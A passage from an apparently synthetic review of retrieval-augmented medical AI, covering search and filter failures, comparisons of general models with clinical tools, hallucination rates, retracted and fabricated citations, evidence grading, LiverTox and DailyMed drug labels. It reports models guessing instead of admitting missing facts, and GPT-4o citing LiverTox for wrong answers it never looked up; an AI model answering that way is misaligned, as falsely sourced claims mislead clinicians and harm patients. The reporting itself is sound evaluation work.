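Retrieval helped only in the top row. Part of the difference between the first two rows comes from how they are defined, because a model that uses a fact from a passage is likely to cite that passage. The bottom row is stronger evidence because only the search determines which statements are in it. Llama covered 46.7% of those statements from memory, but only 39.4% after reading 16 passages that didn't contain them. It left out some facts it could have written from memory, perhaps because it stayed close to the passages.

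A clinician would find an omission, such as a missing contraindication, hard to spot in a report that otherwise reads well, because there is no false sentence to question.

### Searching with a draft, and filtering the results

Kim and colleagues then tried to repair the two weak stages with methods that other researchers had already developed.

To improve the search, the system uses a draft answer as the query instead of the original question. The model first answers the question from memory, with its reasoning written out. The system removes any references from this draft and searches with the rest. The model then writes its final answer from the original question and the retrieved passages. A draft that names a disease and the tests for it is closer to the passage the model needs than a list of symptoms is. GARAG works on a similar principle.

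To keep irrelevant passages from the answering model, Llama-3.1-8B was trained as a filter on 3,200 pairs of questions and passages that the students had already judged. It answers yes or no to whether a passage contains evidence for a question. The filter reads the top 256 passages and discards those it rejects, and the answering model receives the highest-ranked ones that remain. If the filter rejects everything, the model answers from memory.

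They tested both repairs on 2,374 questions from five public medical exams. Llama-3.1-8B answered 53.9% correctly from memory and 56.0% with conventional RAG. The filter alone raised this to 57.8%, the new query alone to 58.7%, and the two together to 60.5%. The larger Llama-3.1-70B went from 66.0% to 68.6% with both repairs, and the new query alone accounted for nearly all of that gain, reaching 68.4%.

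The experts then repeated their checks on 27 JAMA Clinical Challenges, which are published patient cases with a multiple-choice question about the diagnosis or the next step. With conventional RAG, 41.7% of the top eight passages were relevant, and together they covered 33.6% of the must-have statements. With the repaired version, these figures rose to 53.7% and 41.1%. The repairs improved the stages they targeted, but 36.3% of the passages the model cited were still irrelevant.

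Searching with a draft fails when the draft is wrong. In one case about a child, the model's first reasoning favoured parvovirus B19, a common childhood virus, so the search found nothing on the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne bacterial infection. With the repairs in place, 6 of the 27 cases still had no relevant passage in the top eight, compared with 5 under conventional RAG. The new query improved searches that already worked but didn't fix the ones that had failed.

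The filter makes mistakes in both directions. Its F1 score against the experts' judgements was 0.62. F1 combines precision P (the share of the kept passages that are relevant) with recall R (the share of the relevant passages that the filter keeps):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A filter with precision and recall both at 0.62 would score 0.62. About four in ten of the passages it kept would be irrelevant, and it would discard about four in ten of the relevant ones. GPT-4o, used as the filter without special training, scored only 0.44, so a more capable model doesn't automatically recognise useful evidence.

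Kim and colleagues also used 2,019 records of skin consultations from two hospitals, where the models had to list possible diagnoses from the notes. Here even conventional RAG helped the small model. Without retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B put a documented diagnosis first in about 44% of cases. Conventional RAG added 8.2 points and the repaired version 10.5. When dermatologists reviewed 40 of the cases, they found more appropriate diagnoses in the lists made with the repaired search. With every method, including no search, the lists missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in 6 of the 40 cases.

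### Stronger models gain less

Nine models in all answered the exam questions. The table lists them by their score from memory. The last two columns give the change in percentage points.

| Model | From memory | Conventional RAG | Repaired RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | −0.3 | +3.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | −1.1 | +0.6 |
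| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | −1.4 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | −2.6 | −1.0 |

Conventional RAG lowered the scores of six of the nine models. The repaired version beat conventional RAG for all nine, but the two strongest models still scored highest without search. MedGemma, which Google adapted for medicine, behaved much like general models of similar ability.

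The pattern was stronger on the full set of 1,278 JAMA cases. GPT-5.4 scored 85.4% from memory, 80.4% with conventional RAG and 84.4% with the repaired version. By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B gained 5.0 points from the repaired version.

Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of what textbooks and abstracts contain, so retrieved passages add little, and irrelevant ones can still mislead. The results fit this explanation, but the tests use exams and published cases, which mostly cover established medicine that models can recall from training. Retrieval should matter most for material that rarely appears in public tests, such as a hospital's own protocol, a recently approved drug or a new guideline like the one on hepatitis B that Siepmann and colleagues used.

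The study also covers only systems that search once for every question. Newer systems let the model decide whether to search, read the results and search again. Guan and colleagues' mixed results with GPT-5 suggest that the design of the search matters a good deal for a capable model. Kim and colleagues also did not test the stronger models OpenAI has released since GPT-5.4. If the trend holds, a single unfiltered search would make those models less accurate on textbook questions too.

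They advise developers to compare a retrieval system with the same model without retrieval, and to repeat the comparison whenever the model, search method, corpus or intended use changes. Changing the corpus also changed their results.

### General models against clinical tools

Clinicians usually can't make that comparison, because they choose between finished products. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) tested two commercial services for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against three general models.

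The study used 500 questions from MedQA, a public set of licensing-exam questions, and 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations. It also used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone Health had typed into the hospital's own GPT-based assistant. Twelve clinicians scored the answers to the NYU questions from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. This part of the test also included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, as a control.

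| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Clinicians' questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The first two columns of scores come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and the last from the *Peer Review File* that the journal published with the paper. Claude and OpenEvidence differ by only three questions out of 500 on MedQA, but the gap is much wider on HealthBench.

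The reviewers had serious objections to the first version, which contained only the two public tests. HealthBench is an OpenAI test, its only grader was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and an OpenAI model was among the top scorers. One reviewer called this "an unavoidable epistemic circularity". The public questions might also have been in the general models' training data. The researchers had typed questions for the clinical tools into a web browser but sent them to the general models through a programming interface, so hidden instructions and length limits could have affected the two groups differently.

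In response, Vishwanath and colleagues added the clinicians' questions, which had never been public. They replaced the single grader with a majority vote of three models from different companies and agreed that the clinicians' scores should be the main evidence. They kept the browser because the clinical tools had no programming interface. They declined the reviewer's suggestion to match the length and format of the answers, arguing that layout is part of what makes a tool useful.

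The clinicians' scores also have weaknesses. Raters often disagreed on the exact score (an alpha of 0.10 to 0.20), although they were usually within one point of each other and all twelve ranked the general models above the clinical tools. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions, while the general models and OpenEvidence refused 1% to 3%. If the raters gave each refusal the lowest score, UpToDate's remaining answers would average about 3.7, higher than any general model's average. The study found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or hallucinations.

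Raters' comments on low-scoring answers suggest that omissions were part of OpenEvidence's problem, although Vishwanath and colleagues concluded from its lowest score, which was for clarity, that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. In their tally, raters described OpenEvidence's answers as disorganised 13 times, but they also noted incomplete content 15 times and missing safety information 12 times. For GPT-5.2, the last two counts were 8 and 4. Comments were optional, so the counts are rough. Kim and colleagues traced this kind of harm to failed searches, but the tally doesn't show what caused OpenEvidence's omissions.

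### The dispute, and an opposite result

OpenEvidence publicly attacked the paper. Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, quotes the company's complaints that other models had already been exposed to the test questions and answers, and that HealthBench had marked one of OpenEvidence's answers 20% lower for lacking a particular email header. The company also pointed out that the clinicians' questions were added only after the reviewers objected.

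Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. It alleged that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had asked for access to its system to power a competing product and been turned down. Eric Oermann of NYU Langone, one of the researchers, replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests as the journal required. UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce. The researchers had published their scoring guide and some sample questions, but not the full set of questions.

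The complaint that models may have already seen the questions is fair for MedQA and HealthBench, but it doesn't apply to the clinicians' questions, where the general models also did better. OpenEvidence still uses public tests itself. In September 2026 it announced that its new Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA, as Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*.

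Another study from June 2026, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), reached the opposite result. It had 149 US physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions matched to their specialties, with the product names hidden. Each system's score was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1.

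The questions in this study came from OpenEvidence's own users, and OpenEvidence ran the surveys and paid the physicians, although none of the researchers worked for it. About half of the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among those who did not. Its largest lead, 38.8 points, was for the quality of its sources. But in this main part of the study the physicians saw only the text of the answers, without the citations, so that score must reflect how well sourced the text sounded.

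Each study drew its real questions from users of one kind of product, and that kind of product won. Clinicians probably ask different questions of a GPT-based assistant than of a literature service. Grading also mattered. OpenEvidence had trailed badly on HealthBench questions under a panel of AI graders, but when Feng and colleagues also used questions from HealthBench, physicians comparing the answers side by side preferred OpenEvidence by 14.1 points on accuracy. The two studies used different versions of most of the systems, so grading may not explain the whole reversal. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, a separate blinded study across several centres, again found the general model ahead, with ChatGPT-5 Thinking rated above OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, a certified medical device in Europe.

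None of these results measures the effect of retrieval. Vishwanath and colleagues switched on search tools for the general models, so both they and the clinical tools could look things up. The products also differ in their underlying models, instructions, sources and layout, and the clinical tools' makers don't publish most of those details. A weak model with excellent search could score the same as a strong model with poor search. Separating the effect of search from that of the model would require running OpenEvidence with its search turned off, which only the company can do.

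### Guessing when a fact is missing

The harm from a failed search depends partly on whether the model guesses or admits that it lacks the fact. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which models given too little information often answered incorrectly instead of declining to answer.

Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, built a test called AA-Omniscience to measure this habit. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and penalises a wrong answer more than an admission of not knowing. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and declines 20 has a rate of 50%.

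The rates vary widely between current models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. The firm noted that the improvement did not reduce accuracy.

A low rate doesn't mean a model knows much, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. In September, the models with the three lowest rates on Artificial Analysis's list (1%, 12% and 13%) were not among the three most accurate. The test covers many subjects besides medicine, so a model's rate on drug doses could be higher or lower.

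When the search finds nothing useful, as happened for 31% of the questions in Kim and colleagues' study, a model that tends to decline to answer would leave a visible gap in the clinical report where the dose should be, while one that tends to guess would fill in a plausible number.

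## PubMed, clinical reference works and guidelines as sources

PubMed is an index that covers nearly every kind of medical article, including single-patient reports, mouse experiments, trials with thousands of participants and reviews that pool many trials. Each record gives an article's title, authors and journal, usually with an abstract, and links to the full text if a publisher or archive offers it. When a report lists PubMed as its source, the reader learns where the system searched but not what kind of study the evidence came from or how many patients it included.

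An article's presence in PubMed does not certify its findings either. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Disclaimer*, the library selects publications for its databases but does not judge the quality of individual articles. It relies on publishers to find problems and send in corrections and retractions. Some papers bypass the library's selection because a research funder requires authors to deposit them. PubMed also includes preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) from research supported by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Beyond disclaimers* (2024) criticizes this policy, arguing that PubMed holds a growing amount of low-quality research and that the library should curate it.

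### What an abstract leaves out

Many retrieval systems search PubMed's abstracts because they are short, free and available for tens of millions of articles. An abstract reports the main result in a few hundred words, so most of the detail a prescriber needs is only in the full article.

Suppose a system is drafting treatment advice for the invented 74-year-old with suspected pneumonia, severe kidney disease and a warfarin prescription. It retrieves the abstract of an antibiotic trial, which gives the dose, number of patients and recovery rate, and describes the drug as well tolerated. The full article might add that the trial excluded people with severe kidney disease, that patients with milder kidney disease took half the dose, and that several people on warfarin had serious bleeding. A model given only the abstract could cite the trial accurately for the standard dose and still recommend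 too high a dose for her.

Some systems shorten the text further. *Systematic analysis of hepatotoxicity* describes one that answers questions about whether a compound harms the liver. Its developers collected about 230,000 publications whose full text mentioned both a compound and drug-induced liver injury, but the model received only the titles and abstracts of the five best matches, each cut off at 100 words. An article could therefore be included because of a passage on liver damage that the model never received. The first 100 words of many abstracts cover background and methods.

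Models usually read abstracts well. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* (2026), Wang and Chen had GPT-4o write about 8,500 questions from the abstracts of Cochrane reviews. In their retrieval test, the smaller GPT-4o-mini answered 60.3% correctly from memory, 79.9% when given PubMed's top three results (excluding the original review) and 91.6% when given the original abstract. However, the questions came from abstracts, so every answer was in one, and the test could not show when an abstract leaves out a dose adjustment or side effect.

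### Old studies and conflicting studies

Embedding search ranks articles by their similarity to the query, so it can put a case report ahead of stronger evidence. For example, an article about one woman in her seventies with fever, cough and kidney disease could rank above a trial of 2,000 patients whose abstract mentions only pneumonia.

A PubMed search can also return a study that later work has replaced. Vladika and colleagues cite research showing that the conclusions of 20% to 30% of Cochrane reviews change over time, and PubMed holds the abstracts of both earlier and later versions. The changed verdicts they collected most commonly went from "not enough information" to a definite answer. A system that retrieves the older version may therefore report to a clinician that there is not enough evidence to judge a treatment, years after trials have established whether it works.

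Retrieving newer evidence may not be enough for a model to update medical advice correctly. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) reports a test in which models received an earlier recommendation, its year, the relevant evidence from the updated guideline and an explicit instruction to update the advice. The paper examines the models' failures mainly in this setting, where a poor search could not be the cause.

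Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, tested what happens when retrieved abstracts disagree. They took 1,476 medicines from the Australian regulator's consumer leaflets and asked six standard questions about each, such as how to use it and what its side effects are, taking the correct answers from the leaflets. Their PubMed search returned about 400,000 abstracts from 1975 to 2025, and they kept up to 20 per question, spread across the years.

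A program paired sentences with similar meanings from different abstracts, and a second model estimated the probability that each pair conflicted. Five openly available models answered the questions using the abstracts most similar to each question, the most contradictory ones or the least contradictory ones. Contradictions between similar abstracts made the answers less accurate and less consistent.

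The method probably overcounts conflicts. "The drug was safe" in a study of healthy volunteers and "the drug caused harm" in a study of kidney patients would look contradictory, though both could be true. Such pairs may cause the model much the same difficulty as real conflicts, because it still has to work out which finding applies to the patient. The search also found no usable abstract for 402 of the medicines (27%), although its text-matching rules were fairly strict.

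Systematic reviewers resolve conflicts between trials partly by judging which were better run. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) tested 24 models on the same studies that human reviewers had used. Even the best models disagreed with the published reviews in at least 37% of cases. They handled uncertain evidence badly and did not discount studies with design flaws. In *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, experts who assessed a model-written review of a neuroscience topic similarly complained that it gave minor findings the same weight as established knowledge.

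### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts an article for fraud or serious error, PubMed keeps the record and marks it as retracted. A system that searches PubMed live can therefore filter the article out, but a copy of PubMed made before the retraction won't have the mark.

A model is unlikely to notice on its own that an article has been retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three openly available models, without online search, the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models wrongly said that the articles had not been retracted in 82% to 88% of cases. When they did identify a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason. They rarely made the opposite mistake, with 28 false alarms among 34,070 sound articles. Because a model that always answered "not retracted" would have done almost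 as well, a model's statement that a paper has not been retracted is very weak evidence.

Tools that can search do better, though not reliably. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025. They chose 15 retracted articles: the ten most cited and five of the most recently retracted. For each article, they asked the tools for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the article, and then asked whether it had been retracted and why.

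ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 articles. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are sold for research, did not do so for any article. In topic overviews and article lists, each of the nine tools included between 2 and 8 of the 15 retracted articles without a warning.

The scoring was strict, since "heavily criticised" counted as wrong unless the tool also mentioned the retraction. The sample was small, and all these products have changed since. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that the research tools search databases that their makers do not regularly synchronise with PubMed. That would explain why specialised tools did worse than general ones, but the researchers could not inspect the products to check.

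OpenEvidence, tested separately because it covers only medicine, did well on topic overviews but poorly at identifying retracted articles. According to Quinnipiac University's library guide, outsiders do not know whether OpenEvidence's collection includes retracted papers, or whether it holds full texts or only the data in PubMed records.

In *AI misuse of retracted literature* (2025), Yao, Gu and colleagues asked chatbots about 93 retracted stem cell papers, with questions such as "Which study concludes that [the paper's finding]?" ChatGPT-4o used retracted papers in 74 answers and warned about the retraction in fewer than two-thirds of them. Grok 3 used them in 69 answers and gave a warning in fewer than half. DeepSeek used only one, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers.

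These questions asked for a particular paper, so naming it was correct and the only fault was the missing warning. In a clinical report, the system should normally leave a retracted study out. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend checking each reference against PubMed's retraction notices or Crossref, a registry of published articles, after the model has written its text. This would also catch retracted papers that the model cites from memory.

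### Invented references in published papers

A search can also return a real article that cites articles that don't exist. Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*. They scanned 2,471,758 papers dated from 1 January 2023 to 18 February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, the US archive of full-text articles. These papers contained about 125.6 million references.

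They kept the 97.1 million references (77%) that carried a PubMed identifier, which points to a specific record. A program compared the title and other details in each reference with that record and flagged mismatches. Automatic filters removed formatting errors, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, screened out references that only shortened or misquoted a real title. The program then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted a reference as fabricated if none of them had its title.

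The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Many of the affected papers contained more than one fabricated reference. The number of fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. The sharpest increase came in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were spreading, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The timing suggests that these tools were a cause, but the audit could not establish this, as a summary in Practical Neurology points out. Dishonest authors and paper mills (businesses that sell fake articles) also invent references.

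Three reviewers checked 500 entries without knowing how the program had classified them. Based on their judgements, Topaz and colleagues estimated that 91% of the program's fabrication findings were correct, so about 360 of the 4,046 findings may be false alarms. The validation did not measure how many fabrications the program missed. The real total is probably higher, because the audit covered only references with a PubMed identifier and would have missed invented articles cited without one.

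Even so, the audit found only one fabricated reference per 24,000 it checked. An invented article has no PubMed record, so a search of abstracts won't retrieve it. The danger is greater for systems that read full text. If a published paper cites a nonexistent article for a dosing claim, a model can repeat the claim and cite the paper. A clinician who follows the citation will find a real paper that contains the claim, and would discover the problem only by checking that paper's references too. Topaz told ThePrint that publishers have yet to correct 98.4% of the papers the team flagged.

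### Grading the evidence

Cochrane, the WHO and most major guideline groups use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of the evidence for a finding as high, moderate, low or very low. For questions about treatment, evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies are prone to bias, disagree with each other, concern different patients or treatments from those in the question, give imprecise estimates, or probably leave out unpublished negative results. They can raise it, for instance when the effect is very large.

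Under the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence separately for each important outcome, including harms. If several large trials agree that an antibiotic cures pneumonia, but only one small observational study looked at bleeding in people who also take warfarin, certainty about the cure could be high while certainty about bleeding is very low. According to BMJ Best Practice, the overall rating is usually the lowest among the outcomes that are critical to the decision. For the 74-year-old, the overall rating would be very low, although most of the retrieved papers would be good trials.

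GRADE is hard to build into a search engine because it rates a whole body of evidence on one outcome, whereas a search engine ranks documents one at a time. Developers have mostly used simpler substitutes. *Med-R²* (2025) sorts retrieved documents into nine levels of evidence and combines the level with other criteria, including a small model's estimate of how much each document improves the answer. *META-RAG* (2025) borrows from meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of studies. It re-ranks PubMed articles by how reliable they are, whether they agree with the other articles and whether their results apply to the patient.

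Both approaches depend on software judging studies well, including their risk of bias, which is how likely a trial's design or conduct is to distort its result. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, models matched Cochrane's overall judgement in 57.5% of cases on one version of the question and 70% on another. In *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers more often than some pairs of humans agree with each other, but less often than the pairs who agree most, at about 80% of the time.

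Models are worse at recalling how strong the evidence is. Wang and Chen asked GPT-5 to rate, from memory, the quality of the evidence in Cochrane reviews on a five-level scale, and its rating matched the reference label for 38.8% of the reviews. GPT-4o had assigned those labels from the abstracts, so some may be wrong. With American Heart Association (AHA) recommendations, the models put the levels of evidence in roughly the right order but hardly separated them, scoring the strongest at about 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5 and the weakest at 3.6 to 3.8.

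On 10 July, OpenEvidence (2026) announced EvidenceGrade, the most prominent commercial attempt, which gives a letter grade to the evidence behind an answer. The company's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, said in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence* that the system first decides whether a question is suitable for grading, then scores all the retrieved papers for quality, certainty and relevance.

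| Grade | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
| A | The best study designs achievable for the question, such as randomised trials, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limits, such as small samples or observational studies of a treatment |
| C | Narrative reviews, expert opinion, or better designs with several serious limits |
| D | Case reports, laboratory work or reasoning from biological mechanisms |
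| U | No grade possible |

OpenEvidence's letter grades do not correspond to GRADE's levels. An observational study of a treatment can get a B, which OpenEvidence calls moderate evidence, whereas GRADE would normally start it at low. It is also unclear how strong the evidence behind an A is, because a strong recommendation can rest on weak evidence. The AHA rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the evidence for it, and a panel can strongly recommend something on expert opinion alone.

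iatroX, a competitor, lists other weaknesses in *EvidenceGrade vs GRADE*, drawing on OpenEvidence's own account. An automated search may miss studies, especially negative ones. It may also count the same patients twice, for example when an answer cites both a meta-analysis and one of the trials in it. One answer can combine claims about diagnosis, treatment and safety that GRADE would rate separately. OpenEvidence calls the feature a starting point and a complement to formal reviews.

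No independent group appears to have published a test of EvidenceGrade. A useful test would compare its letter grades with the certainty ratings that Cochrane's reviewers gave on the same questions. An independent study, *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026), checked whether OpenEvidence's references exist. It examined all 4,979 citations in answers to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. Most were recent and came from high-impact journals. That is reassuring about the search, but a recent study in a high-impact journal can still be weak.

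### Reference works and guidelines

In a curated source, experts have already read the studies and drawn overall conclusions from them. A system that searches one doesn't need to judge each trial, but it depends on the editors' judgement and on how often they update the source.

| Source | Who writes it | Updating | Access | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatPearls | Clinicians, with editorial review | Article by article | Free to read | Broad, about 9,300 documents |
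| Guidelines | Panels assembled by specialist societies or health agencies | Often at intervals of several years | Often free, though some publishers restrict reuse | Only topics a panel has taken up |
| UpToDate | Specialist authors and editors | Continuous | Subscription | Broad |
| LiverTox | Experts working with the NIH | Drug by drug | Free | Liver injury from over 1,300 medicines |

A developer can't copy UpToDate into a corpus without a licence, which helps explain why StatPearls appears in far more research systems than UpToDate does. Its wider use is therefore little evidence that it is the better source.

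Guidelines give clinicians the most direct advice of these sources, but they can lag behind the research. The WHO's hepatitis B threshold went unchanged for nine years before the 2024 revision. Guidelines are also awkward to search. Wang and Chen collected 289 guideline documents, ranging from 3 pages to more than 100, and divided them into 13,290 pieces of about 2,000 characters each. Splitting documents this way can separate a recommendation from its evidence rating, and a system that retrieves only the recommendation could present weak advice as firm.

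### A system that searches only LiverTox

LiverTox is a curated source on one narrow topic, liver injury caused by drugs. Some drugs injure the liver in a small number of patients regardless of dose, and a doctor who suspects this has to work out which of the patient's medicines is responsible. LiverTox has a monograph on each drug that describes the known pattern of injury, its usual timing and what to do. Each drug also has a letter grade for how well established its link to liver injury is, with A for a well-known cause.

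*Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury* (Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses 1,343 monographs, split into 8,759 segments of about 1,500 characters and indexed by embedding. If a question names a drug, the system searches only that drug's monograph. It ranks the segments by similarity, with extra weight for the more clinically useful sections, and gives the model the top five. The model's answer cites the sections it used.

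Three liver specialists wrote 25 questions. Four models answered them using the retrieved segments. GPT-4o also answered them twice without retrieval, once with no restriction on sources and once after being told to refer only to LiverTox. The specialists scored all 150 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

| Model | Retrieval from LiverTox | Accuracy | Completeness |
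|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.58 | 4.26 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Yes | 4.40 | 4.10 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Yes | 4.30 | 3.98 |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 3.78 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | No | 3.64 | 3.50 |
| GPT-4o, told to refer only to LiverTox | No | 3.24 | 3.36 |

The specialists found no hallucinations in the 100 answers written with retrieval and several in the answers written without it. Without retrieval, GPT-4o rated the epilepsy drug phenytoin D for its link to liver injury, but its LiverTox rating is A. It also wrongly linked two other drugs to liver cancer and cirrhosis. The instruction to refer only to LiverTox didn't help, because the model had no copy to consult. It still began answers about phenytoin and the antidepressant duloxetine with "According to the LiverTox database" and then gave the wrong letter. The citation would give a clinician more reason to trust these answers than ones with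 no source, although they were no more accurate.

The comparison favours retrieval in one respect, because the specialists counted any statement not in LiverTox as a hallucination, even a true one that GPT-4o remembered from another source. The phenytoin and duloxetine errors, however, were errors under any standard. With retrieval, Mistral-7B, the smallest model, made no hallucinated statements but was only slightly more accurate than GPT-4o working from memory, so sticking to the source was not enough to produce a very good answer.

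Retrieval was also easier here than in a search of PubMed. The system found the relevant entry for all 25 questions, largely because each drug has its own monograph that can be found directly by the drug's name. In Kim and colleagues' test with a mixed corpus, the search often found nothing useful.

Rao and colleagues used questions about well-documented drugs under their generic names and did not test brand names or newer drugs with short entries. They also left for later work patients with liver damage who take several medicines, any of which could be the cause, although this is the situation in which doctors usually consult LiverTox.

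## Drug labels on DailyMed as the source for prescribing text

DailyMed has a separate label for each company's product, so a popular drug may have many. A system that looks up a dose there has to choose a label before it can find the right passage. LiverTox has one monograph per drug, so a system can find the right one by name.

A drug label covers a medicine's approved uses, doses, warnings, interactions and contraindications (situations in which the drug should not be used). Companies submit it to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in an electronic format called Structured Product Labeling. The National Library of Medicine then publishes it on DailyMed.

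### What a label file contains

Proficient Rx's *CLARITHROMYCIN tablets, for oral use* (2024) is a typical file. Proficient Rx is a repackager, a company that buys another manufacturer's tablets and sells them in its own bottles. The file begins with a set identifier that stays the same across revisions, a version number that rises with each one, and a date. A short summary called the highlights comes next, followed by the full text in numbered sections. Each main section has a code that is the same in every company's file.

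| Section | Code |
|---|---|
| 1 Indications and usage | 34067-9 |
| 2 Dosage and administration | 34068-7 |
| 3 Dosage forms and strengths | 43678-2 |
| 4 Contraindications | 34070-3 |
| 5 Warnings and precautions | 43685-7 |

Later sections cover side effects, drug interactions and use in groups such as pregnant women and older people. Many subsections have no code of their own. In this file, the subsections on uses, doses and contraindications all share the code for "unclassified", so a program can find the advice on kidney disease only by its title or its position within section 2. Labels for many older drugs use an earlier format without numbered sections.

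MedicalOS's link for clarithromycin contains a set identifier. On DailyMed, such a link opens the current version of the label, so a clinician who follows it months later may read different text from what the model used. Storing the version number and date with the link would solve this. Version numbers don't show which company's label is newer, though, because each company counts its own revisions. Proficient Rx's 2024 label is version 1, although clarithromycin has been on the US market since 1991. FDA's *CLARITHROMYCIN extended-release tablets, for oral use* (2025) is version 12.

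### What the FDA has reviewed

The FDA approves the label of a new prescription drug together with the drug, and a generic's label must match the brand's with few exceptions. DailyMed, however, publishes the text that companies most recently submitted. According to the National Library of Medicine's *DailyMed Overview*, this text may differ from the latest approved label and from the one that comes with the product, and the FDA may not have verified it. The library doesn't review the files. The FDA gives a similar warning about its own online label repository. It adds that it doesn't review and approve most over-the-counter drugs, which companies may sell if they follow the applicable rules.

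The highlights of Proficient Rx's label contain the text "Error! Hyperlink reference not valid." where a section number should follow three drugs that patients must not combine with clarithromycin. The error suggests that nobody proofread the file, but it doesn't affect the medical content.

A clinician who needs the approved wording can look in Drugs@FDA, a separate database. It has current and archived labels, approval letters and review documents (Pediatric Trials Network, 2026). FDALabel, another FDA search tool, is not an independent check on DailyMed because both use the same database, according to an archived FDA page from 2022.

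How quickly a change reaches DailyMed depends on the company. When the FDA approves a new warning, its letter usually gives the company 14 days to submit the updated file. Generic manufacturers and repackagers then have to update their own labels. Companies can also add some safety warnings before the FDA has approved the wording, so the text on DailyMed may be newer or older than the approved label.

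Clarithromycin labels can differ in how up to date they are. Proficient Rx's label lists changes to the contraindications and drug interactions in May 2023, and marks as changed a paragraph that rules out taking clarithromycin with lurasidone, an antipsychotic. PrescriberPoint's *Get your patient on Clarithromycin*, a commercial site's copy of another clarithromycin label, lists no major change after September 2019. A system that used this copy would probably miss the lurasidone warning. The delay may come from the website rather than from the company that wrote the label, but the effect on the prescription would be the same.

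### Many labels for one drug

An off-patent drug may have labels from the brand's manufacturer, several generic manufacturers and many repackagers. Different formulations usually have separate labels, and so do some strengths. Proficient Rx's label covers only a 500 mg tablet, while a separate file on the FDA site, dated October 2023, covers a 250 mg tablet. The Pediatric Trials Network therefore tells users to match the formulation, strength and manufacturer before they open an entry.

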